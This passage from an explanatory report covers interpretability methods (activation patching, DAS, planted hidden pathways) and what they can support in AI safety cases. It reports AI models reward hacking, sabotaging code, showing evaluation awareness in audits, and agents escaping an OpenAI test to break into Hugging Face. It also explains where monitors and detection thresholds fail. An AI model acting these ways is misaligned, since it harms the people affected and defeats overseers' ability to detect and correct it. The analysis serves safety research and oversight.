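They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small's name-completion task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 and 10 use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for the position signal among the MLP's 3,072 hidden values, and then in the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP compresses its hidden values into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected.

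| What they patched | MLP: logit difference lost | MLP: wrong name predicted | Residual stream: logit difference lost | Residual stream: wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A loss above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so there they removed the part that the three main copying heads ignore.)

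Removing the part of the MLP direction that no later computation uses eliminated most of the effect, though it should make little difference if the direction carried the signal. Replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names, places and sentence templates, so DAS had not simply memorised its training examples. They even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

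A similar effect may explain why ROME, a method that edits a fact a model recalls by slightly changing one MLP's weights, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction, and that this intervention stops working when the direction's disconnected part is removed. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores a fact, though this isn't a problem if the goal is only to change the model's answer.

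### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, disagree. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they regard such directions as genuine discoveries about how a network spreads information over many neurons.

They first apply the disconnected-part check to the tiny network's third hidden value, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching with this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the correct answer.

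The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the check as patching along the whole line through the remainder, which means rescaling it to length 1. In this network, rescaling restores the full output of 5, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss larger. It also restores the full output for the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the correct one only 20%. Neither version of the check can identify the correct direction in the tiny network, so Wu and colleagues are right that the check is not a general definition of an illusion.

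Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiments. They consider a direction that changes 4.2% of answers a failed search, and say the fall in logit difference can exaggerate a small effect. If a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and a patch lowers it to 50.25%, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a signal, and that three with an effect of this size would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that the factual-recall experiment trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. This objection is convincing, because almost any direction that affects the output could be trained to turn one fixed answer into another.

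The two groups agree more about GPT-2 than their language suggests. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, they changed about 70% of answers through the residual stream and 4% through the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. The groups differ on how to describe a direction in the MLP that still affects the output. The MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel out. If so, patching one reveals real structure. Makelov and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, and that a change of coordinates in their tiny network makes the misleading direction look like the correct one. They consider cancellation unlikely because it would have to be almost exact, and because their argument predicts such a direction in nearly every MLP between two communicating components.

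Even if the signals cancel, the MLP contributes almost nothing to the choice of name in ordinary runs. Patching one of two cancelling signals can show what the later layers are able to respond to, but the claim that GPT-2 uses this MLP to transmit name position would still be wrong.

Wu and colleagues also say that interchange interventions stay, by construction, within the states that inputs can produce. That is true of swapping the tiny network's whole hidden layer, which gives (5, 0, 5). But patching only the third value gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces. This patch is harmless because the output does not depend on the first value, so an unnatural state is not enough to show that a patch is misleading.

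### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Standard DAS may only rotate a model's activations before it swaps some of the resulting values. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the search may use any reversible map. They prove that some map then matches any algorithm to any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
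2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every output is reachable from some setting of each layer's activations.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to stand for the algorithm's steps.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

The second assumption lets the map identify the input from the activation, and the third ensures that some activation yields whatever output the algorithm requires. An unrestricted map can therefore compute the algorithm's output itself and return an activation that yields it. The third assumption doesn't require that any input produce that activation.

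Sutter and colleagues tested this with untrained Pythia language models, which had random weights. Their algorithm for name completion first determines the order of the names and then chooses one. When the map was a flexible neural network, swapping activations changed the answers as the algorithm predicted in 100% of cases. The untrained models could not do the task, so the map must have supplied the algorithm. When the map was a rotation, the match was close to perfect only in a fully trained model. Flexible maps did have limits in practice, since one algorithm for a simpler task never matched much better than chance.

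Restricting the search to rotations makes false matches harder to produce but doesn't rule them out, because the misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found were all linear. Taking replacement values from real runs doesn't rule them out either, because both groups did so. A successful swap is evidence about the model only if the method could have failed, and running the method on an untrained copy of the model is an easy way to test that.

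### How far patched states stray

Grant and colleagues prove that mixing coordinates from natural states must sometimes produce an unnatural one. Suppose a class's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. One state is $c + (r, 0)$ and another is $c + (0, r)$. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $c + (r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

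$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt2$$

If natural states fill a disc, taking one coordinate from each of two states can produce a state 41% farther from the center than any natural one. A convex region never produces states outside itself in this way only if it is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. ManifoldShap's guarantee that unused features get zero credit depends on the same shape. States outside the region may still be uncommon. If natural states were spread evenly over the disc, only about 9% of random pairs would produce one.

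Grant and colleagues also measured three methods on Llama-family language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- *mean-difference patching*, which adds the difference between two groups' average activations;
- reconstruction by a *sparse autoencoder*, which rebuilds an activation from a few learned features;
- Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to replace.

Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that one set of points must move to match another. For all three methods, the altered activations were farther from natural ones than natural samples were from each other. They say that this alone does not invalidate any method.

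They call divergence harmless if the later computation ignores it, and *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in a context the researcher didn't test. They built a small example with two kinds of state in class A and two in class B. Three later units read the state, and the network answers A if their sum is positive. Mean-difference patching should turn B into A.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
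|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches produce the answer A, but the first does so through unit 3, which no natural state activates. It is correct to say of either patch that adding the vector makes the network answer A, but wrong to say that the first reproduces the way the network recognises A. Grant and colleagues therefore hold that the harm from unnatural activations depends on the claim. Even a divergence from natural activations that later layers ignore can matter if the claim concerns the individual steps within a layer.

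They suggest moving a patched state to the nearest blend of natural class A states and checking whether the effect remains. In this example it disappears, and they take this to confirm that the divergence caused it. But the effect also disappears for the second kind of B, whose patch worked through a unit that class A does use. Both patched states move to the midpoint between the two A states, which the network does not classify as A.

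A patch can also cause problems that appear only in untested contexts. Suppose we extend the example with a signal that makes the network answer C when the signal exceeds 1. After the patch, a signal of 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tests the patch only with weak signals would see the expected answer every time.

Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the DAS training objective. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the values the hypothesis assigns to the patched state, and they penalise the replacement's distance from that average. This pulls the replacement towards a conditional baseline. In a simulated network, training on the penalty alone gave a distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for training on outputs alone, while accuracy was almost identical (99.9% and 99.7%). Accuracy on familiar cases is therefore a poor measure of divergence. On held-out groups of classes,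 the penalty gave better results, and distance during training explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. They acknowledge that a smaller distance does not guarantee that no hidden pathway is active, and that they have no general method for identifying harmful divergence.

### Pathways planted on purpose

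No one can normally check whether a patch succeeded for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding pathways of their own to four language models: GPT-2 small, two Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway unit computes

$$\text{ReLU}(u\cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP, $u$ is a chosen direction and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The threshold $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $u\cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt, so the unit outputs zero on all of them. Like the two-part program that Slack and colleagues used to fool SHAP, the altered model behaves normally on every real case in the test.

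The first of the four kinds of pathway consists of new silent units that affect the output directly. The second pushes one existing neuron, and the third pushes 64. Liu and Chen call these three visible because they take individual units outside their normal range. The fourth, called in-range, pushes 128 neurons but keeps each within its normal range, so only the combination is unusual.

The models chose between "is" and "are" to agree with a subject, or between "he" and "she". Liu and Chen tried 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions, including full patches, exaggerated mean-difference vectors and several versions of DAS. They ran each intervention with the planted pathways on and off. They labelled an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer with the pathways on but the answer flipped with them off.

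They scored possible warning signs by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Two common measures of how unnatural a patched activation is are its distance from the nearest natural activation and its distance from a flat surface fitted to its neighbours (local PCA). On the pronoun task, both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. On the agreement task, the scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.62.

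Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while genuine successes often need a larger change. Scores this far below chance may depend on how strong they made the pathways. But, more basically, distance can't always distinguish changes that switch on a dormant pathway from changes that don't. In the invented network with two heads that always agree, the natural states are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). Changing one head on a prompt with $s=+1$ gives (−1, +1) or (+1, −1). These are equally far from the natural states, but only the second switches on the dormant pathway.

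### What a distance threshold can flag

*reward-lens*, the software library for reward models, includes a tool that fits a normal distribution to each component's natural activations. For a patched activation $a$, it calculates the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the spread and correlation of the natural values:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. The tool flags the patch if $D$ exceeds 2. It then labels the divergence harmless if the patch changes the output by less than a tenth of the original difference between the runs, and pernicious otherwise.

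The threshold is stricter for larger components. If an activation consists of $d$ normally distributed numbers, the average of $D^2$ over natural activations is $d$. On ordinary text, $D$ would rarely exceed 2 for a component with one number, but it would typically be about 8 for an attention head with 64, so the tool would flag nearly all of the head's activations.

Checking each component separately also misses impossible combinations. In the two-head network, −1 is a normal value for either head, so the tool would flag neither patch. The second label has a different weakness, because a component that the model uses should also have a large effect when patched. The library's documentation says Grant and colleagues showed that a sizeable share of large patching effects are spurious. They showed that divergence is common and constructed examples of harm, but they did not measure that share.

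Grant and colleagues use a more direct check, adding the unnatural part of a patched activation to natural activations and seeing whether the output changes. In Liu and Chen's experiments, this check's AUROC among successful interventions ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, depending on the model, task and kind of pathway.

### Testing the layers after the patch

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines what happens after the patch. For each later MLP neuron, they record its normal range in natural runs that end in the same answer. They repeat the patched run with every such neuron held within its range and calculate

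$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{held})\big)}{\text{typical } |LD|}$$

$LD$ is the logit difference after the patch, and $LD_{held}$ is the logit difference with the neurons held in range. The denominator is the median size of the logit difference in natural runs. A score of 1 means holding the neurons in range reduces the patched run's logit difference by as much as a natural run typically has.

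This test distinguishes the two patches in the invented network. Changing $h_2$ to −1 raises the output from 1 to 5. The unit that detects the mismatch is always 0 in natural runs, so the test holds it at 0, which returns the output to 1 and gives a score of 4. Changing $h_1$ to −1 lowers the output to −1 without activating that unit, so the score is 0.

HPC is a conditional baseline applied to the layers after the patch. It replaces their unusual values with values consistent with the model's answer. The original patch can break the link between two heads, as an interventional baseline does. HPC then tests whether the patch's effect depends on unnatural activity in the later layers.

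On the visible pathways, HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model and task. These scores partly reflect the design of the benchmark, because holding a new silent unit at zero is nearly the same as switching the pathway off, which is how the benchmark obtains the correct label. The in-range pathways are a fairer test. The last column of the table shows a version of HPC that first moves each layer's activations towards nearby natural ones.

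| Model and task, in-range pathways | Local-PCA distance | HPC | HPC with nearby natural activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, pronouns | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
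| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

HPC fails on many of these pathways because it conditions each neuron on the answer separately and ignores how the neurons vary together. Conditioning on the combination helps in most cases, but it requires an estimate of which combinations are natural, much as conditional Shapley values require a second model. The estimate also comes from the benchmark's own prompts, so the test would count an internal state as unnatural even if an unusual prompt outside the benchmark could produce it.

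### How often a search finds the wrong mechanism

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with visible pathways, it mostly found those pathways. They supplied more than half of the decision's margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes, depending on the model and the kind of pathway. In-range pathways supplied that much in only 6% to 25% of successes. On the agreement task, visible pathways did so in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 small but in up to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

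In another test, DAS could not use either the direction it had found in the unmodified model or the 32 main directions of variation at the site. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, this restricted search still succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples with visible pathways, and every success depended mainly on a planted pathway. The success rate alone would have suggested that the model kept some pronoun information outside the excluded directions.

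Penalising unnatural activity in the later layers steered DAS towards the natural mechanism only when the search was unrestricted. In GPT-2 small, the penalty reduced the share of the unrestricted search's successes that relied on visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. With the restricted search, at least 92% of the remaining successes on the pronoun task still relied on those pathways.

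These results show what DAS does when a convenient hidden pathway exists. Liu and Chen built their pathways to be convenient and designed half of them to push towards one of the two answers. To test whether ordinary models contain similar pathways, they applied HPC to four unmodified models and added the name-completion task for three of them.

In GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes had an HPC score above 1 for every combination of model, task and standard intervention, and in Qwen2.5-7B none did. Even the restricted search usually produced activations that looked normal. When Liu and Chen excluded only one main direction in Pythia-6.9B, along with the one DAS had found, none of the search's 2,232 successes across the three tasks scored above 1. The most likely explanation is that the model spreads the real signal over more directions than they excluded.

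Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 restricted successes scored above 1 with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 did with four excluded. On the pronoun task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from patches at the final token that pushed normally active neurons beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because no one knows the correct label in an unmodified model, and because later layers may react to the test itself in a way that inflates the score.

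The same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the planted pathways were visible, but at most 2.6% when they were in-range. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence against visible pathways but almost no evidence against in-range ones.

These results also come from a fairly mild intervention, in which Liu and Chen patched the residual stream at a single position, mostly using prompts that differed in one respect. Causal scrubbing and other circuit tests mix far more activations in a single run, and no comparable benchmark yet measures how often mixing on that scale gives misleading results. When a circuit fails under resampling, researchers therefore still cannot tell whether the circuit is incomplete or the mixing itself caused the failure.

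## What each baseline would let a safety case claim

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to rely on the evidence at hand, even if researchers have left open whether a circuit failed a test because it lacked a component or because the patch disturbed the model. Several AI companies plan to set out their reasons for such decisions in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

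A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting them. For example, the claim might be that a coding model will not sabotage the software it writes, and the evidence might be that sabotage stopped in 200 test runs once researchers replaced the output of one component. The argument explains why a result from those runs supports a claim about deployment. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for AI because it offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. For mechanistic evidence, the argument has to cover the baseline, because the baseline determines what the experiment removed and what the later layers received instead.

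Feakins and colleagues also object that AI developers write safety cases about finished models. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test planes didn't crash. Few such decisions determine what a trained network computes, so developers have hoped that interpretability could give them a reason to expect good behaviour other than a record of past good behaviour.

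### Features of high concern

Roger Grosse of Anthropic worked out an early version of this idea in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published in November 2024. ASL-4 was a level on the company's scale of AI risk, and the sketches concern models capable of sabotage. Grosse presented them as hypothetical and wrote that none fully succeeds. The one based on interpretability works roughly as follows:

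1. Researchers break the model's activations into features, using sparse autoencoders or a similar method.
2. They pick out *features of high concern*, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan. Features of medium concern, such as lying, are a problem only in some contexts, since a model may lie when it plays a character.
3. They monitor these features in deployment. If features of high concern activate more than a handful of times, the company withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.
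4. They steer features to check whether the model acts differently when it believes that it is in deployment rather than in a test.
5. One team trains models to misbehave in particular situations, and another team tries to catch them with the same tools.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find the features in step 2, a problem that the sketch lists as open. A feature of high concern should almost never activate in a model fit for release, but methods such as sparse autoencoders learn only the features that occur in their data. Researchers could look for such features in the model before safety training, in transcripts of harmful behaviour from elsewhere, or in a model they have prompted or steered to misbehave. All of these sources supply activations from outside the deployment distribution, so researchers have to assume that a feature found there would also activate if the released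 model misbehaved.

Anthropic has since moved its industry recommendations away from AI Safety Levels and towards strong arguments for safety. The sketch is now out of date, but any developer who wants to use mechanistic evidence will still need claims like the four below.

### "This component produces the behaviour on the tested prompts"

Suppose a developer claims that one attention head makes a model refuse dangerous requests, at least on the test prompts. Under an interventional baseline, the developer replaces the head's output with its output on random prompts and finds that refusals stop. This shows that the later layers respond when the head's output doesn't match the rest of the model, but it may not show how they produce refusals in ordinary runs. In the invented network with two heads whose outputs always match, $h_2$ had the larger effect even though it contributes nothing on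 any natural prompt.

Conditional evidence, by contrast, shows that the head's output is associated with refusal in states the model actually reaches, but not that the output affects refusal. The evidence would be just as strong for a copy of the output that no later layer uses.

The developer can narrow the gap by replacing the head's output with its output on a harmless request, a swap for which the hypothesis predicts a specific new answer. The developer can also repeat the swap while holding later neurons within their natural range. A successful prediction about new prompts is better still. For example, Gao and colleagues used a weight-sparse circuit to predict a mistake with nested lists.

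This claim is the easiest of the four to support, but a safety case needs it least because the developer already knows how the model behaves on the test prompts. It matters mainly as a premise for claims about other prompts.

### "No mechanism for the harmful behaviour exists"

Ordinary testing already gives a limit on how often a behaviour occurs. If it occurs on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that $N$ independent prompts all miss it is $(1-p)^N$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

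$$p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If the behaviour never appears in 10,000 tests, the developer can be 95% confident that it occurs on fewer than 0.03% of prompts of the same kind. Mechanistic evidence has to add to what these tests already show.

A clean result from a conditional baseline adds almost nothing to the behavioural test. If every replacement fits the other activations, the patched runs resemble ordinary test runs, which the developer already knows are harmless.

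Interventional evidence covers more than conditional evidence because it creates combinations that the test prompts never produced, but it cannot cover every combination. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and neurons or directions would add more. The replacement values are also limited to those that some test prompt produced. Suppose the invented network has a third head that outputs 0 on every tested prompt and 1 on a rare trigger phrase, and that the 1 makes the later layers produce harmful behavior. Resampling this head from the test prompts always returns 0, so neither baseline would reveal the mechanism. To find it, a researcher would have to think of inserting a 1.

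Steering can insert such values, but it raises false alarms. A model that can describe a crime in a novel probably has some internal setting that would make it describe one in reply to an innocent question. A broad enough search would find "a mechanism" for harm in almost any capable model, so the claim that a model has none is probably false. A more useful claim is that no input the model will receive activates the mechanism.

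Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, takes a similar view of clean results. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." A developer can make such a failure more informative by having a separate team plant mechanisms and reporting how many the search found. Liu and Chen's experiments suggest that the result would depend heavily on the kind of mechanism planted, since their threshold caught most of the visible pathways and almost none of the in-range ones.

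The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on a more ambitious remedy. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hope of using a model's learned algorithm and a description of its inputs to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, without needing an example of the failure. A safety case could then state a probability instead of claiming that "no mechanism exists". This is still a research plan, and the estimate would be only as accurate as the description of the inputs.

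### "Disabling this component prevents the behaviour"

The objection to unnatural activations is much weaker if the developer will release the model with a component permanently set to zero, because later layers will receive zero from that component in every deployed run. An experiment that sets the component to zero therefore tests the system people will use, while resampling or mean ablation tests a different system.

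A conditional baseline is unsuitable for the main test because it is designed to preserve information. If the replacement still carries the harmful intent, the behaviour should continue, and a developer who misread this as a failure might discard a good safeguard. The comparison is still useful for checking that the behaviour depends on the intent, in which case it should continue when the replacement carries the same intent and stop when it does not.

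Backup components, like the spare name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, are the main source of false assurance. Because of these backups, a component may be necessary on the test prompts even though the model can produce the same behaviour without it on other prompts. The ablation may also have stopped the behaviour by damaging the model generally, which would show up as worse results on ordinary tasks.

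Another problem is that the developer has nothing to prevent when the model has never misbehaved. The usual substitute is a *model organism*, a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Suppose disabling a feature stops the misbehaviour in three model organisms. A method that works on only half of all model organisms would still pass all three tests one time in eight. To be 95% confident that a method works on at least 90% of them, a developer would need 29 successes in a row. The model organisms would also have to resemble a random sample of the ways a model could go wrong, and nobody knows how to draw that sample.

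### "Watching this component will reveal the behaviour in deployment"

A monitor reads a component and raises an alarm without replacing the component's value, so it needs a reliable association between the reading and the behaviour. That association can be measured from recordings of ordinary runs and summarised with conditional values. A monitor can therefore read a copy that later layers ignore, as long as it remains a copy.

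*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, offers evidence of this kind. Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies *reward hacking*, in which a model cheats to get a high score on a task. Its researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, to detect the signal in real time. Detection does not require the signal to cause the cheating.

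Whether a probe's association runs through the mechanism starts to matter when deployment differs from the probe's training data. An association that does is more likely to survive than one that depends on two components happening to agree. Interventional evidence can help a developer choose which component to monitor, and can also show that one is not enough. In the invented network, the harmful combination is $h_1=+1$ with $h_2=-1$, and both values are normal for the head that produces them. A monitor on either head alone would detect nothing unusual, so the developer has to monitor the pair.

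The harder problem is often false alarms. If a model handles 10 million sessions and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless session in 100,000, there will be 100 false alarms. Under the rule in Grosse's sketch, the developer would then have to withdraw a safe model. To expect no more than five false alarms, the developer would need a false-alarm rate of at most one in 2 million. The developer can measure this rate on harmless traffic, but measuring how many harmful sessions the monitor misses requires examples of harm, so the developer again needs model organisms.

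| Claim | What interventional evidence supports | What conditional evidence supports | Main risk | What would narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It produces the behaviour on the tested prompts | Later layers respond to the component when it disagrees with the rest | The component's value goes with the behaviour in natural states | Credit for a dormant pathway (interventional) or an unused copy (conditional) | Predicted swaps with later neurons held in range; predictions on new prompts |
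| No mechanism exists | The combinations tried did not cause harm | Little beyond the behavioural tests | False assurance from untried values and combinations; false alarms from steering | A measured detection rate on planted mechanisms; a search for triggering inputs |
| Disabling it prevents the behaviour | The behaviour stops with this replacement on these prompts | The hypothesised information is what matters | Backup routes; general damage | Tests of the model exactly as released, on new prompts and ordinary tasks |
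| Watching it will reveal the behaviour | Which components the behaviour depends on | The reading and the behaviour occur together on the data studied | A link that breaks in deployment; too many false alarms | Error rates on real traffic and on varied model organisms |

### When a dormant pathway is the hazard

Makelov et al. and Liu and Chen treat a dormant pathway as a source of error, and it is one when the goal is to explain behaviour on the test prompts. For a safety case, the same pathway may be the main concern. Suppose an output of 5 from the invented network is a harmful act, and 10,000 test prompts never produce it. An explanation of those 10,000 runs should leave the pathway out. But if the heads disagree on some prompt in deployment, the pathway will cause the harm that the safety case ruled out.

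The 0.03% limit from those tests still allows up to 3,000 harmful acts over 10 million sessions, and it applies only if deployment prompts resemble test prompts. Conditional evidence cannot improve on that limit here, because the two heads get the same credits whether or not the pathway exists. The interventional experiment reveals the pathway, but its result would be the same whether a common phrase could activate the pathway or no text could.

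Safety engineers deal with part of this problem by assuring a system only within its *operational design domain*, the environmental conditions it was designed for (Long, 2026, *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*). If the invented network read only a standard form with ten boxes, its developer might show that no way of filling in the boxes makes the heads disagree. The pathway would then be irrelevant to the safety case. A public chatbot's domain has no clear edge, because it accepts any text, including documents and web pages that its users did not write. Long doubts that safety engineers' methods transfer easily to advanced AI, and limiting the domain does not transfer easily to a public chatbot.

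The hazard is real if some permitted input activates the pathway. A search that finds such an input also gives the developer an example to study. A proof that no such input exists would show that the alarm was false, but such proofs are out of reach for large models with open-ended inputs. Most often the search will find nothing. That result is some evidence against the hazard if the same search usually finds the triggers for pathways that another team has planted, but very little if nobody has tested the search this way.

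Even a proof that a pathway is closed would need to be renewed as the system changes. The earlier layers determine which internal states are reachable, so further training can open the pathway. New tools and longer documents can do the same by changing the inputs. Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety case should last through a system's whole life, which matters here because each update could make a harmless pathway dangerous.

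If a developer finds a harmful pathway but no input that reaches it, one option is to release the model and monitor it for the combination of activations that the interventional experiment identified as causing the harm. This adds little burden if the combination never occurs, but it covers only the pathways that the search has found.

### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor needs four things before giving much weight to a claim about a model's internals.

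- **The baseline, stated in advance.** Effect sizes depend so heavily on the ablation that a developer who tries several baselines and reports one can choose the conclusion. The plan should also specify the prompts, whether later components recompute, and how large an effect would count against the claim. If an optimiser selected the component, the assessor should see the same search run on an untrained copy of the model.
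- **Results under both kinds of baseline.** If the hypothesis is right, the output should change when the replacement comes from random prompts and stay the same when it comes from prompts that match on the hypothesised information. If both replacements change the output, the component carries something else that matters or the patch has disturbed the later layers. If neither does, the model may not use the component, or it may have a backup.
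- **A reachability check.** For every harmful effect that depends on an unnatural state, the developer should report how they searched for an input that produces a similar state, how much computing time they spent, and how often the same search finds planted triggers.
- **Background data that the developer did not choose.** A company can hide a feature's influence by selecting the comparison cases, as Laberge and colleagues showed for SHAP. The same could happen with the prompts that supply replacement activations. The assessor should draw them at random from deployment records, or write them independently if the records are private.

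Without these baselines, mechanistic evidence could become what safety engineers call paper safety, meaning documents written to approve a decision already made. All four require access to the model's activations, or a trusted party who can run the experiments, so an assessor who can only send prompts cannot check the claims.

### How laboratories use this evidence now

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that involved hundreds of people and identified nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. The plan to rest the case on three separate pillars (what the model can do, whether it is aligned,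 and whether the company could control it) proved inadequate for current models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are behavioural evidence. The step from evidence to rating is still informal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the "low" rating for the next model but says such judgments ultimately rest on "vibes".

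Newer assessments include evidence from internals, mostly as readings of activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed that in some cases the model had evaluation awareness that was absent from its output. A description good enough to rebuild an activation shows what the activation contains, but not whether later layers use that content, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sensibly checked their findings with independent methods.

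*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in the card for Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A score of 6 means that the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. This is a causal claim, but a judge reached it by reviewing readings. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

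An intervention could supply such an estimate. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda lists Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which included the steering test, among the case studies that influenced the Google DeepMind team. The rise in misaligned answers under steering might reflect how an unsuspecting model would behave, or it might be an effect of putting the model in an unnatural state. Steering by the same amount in random directions or using more realistic test prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

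Investigators have lacked mechanistic evidence when they needed it. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that neither OpenAI's 51-page report nor the 91 pages by the evaluation organisation METR contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". METR worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the model. Interpretability tools might not have helped much, since Henry quotes the view of Nanda, Engels and colleagues that most existing techniques struggle with agents and long chains of reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team was giving up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems.

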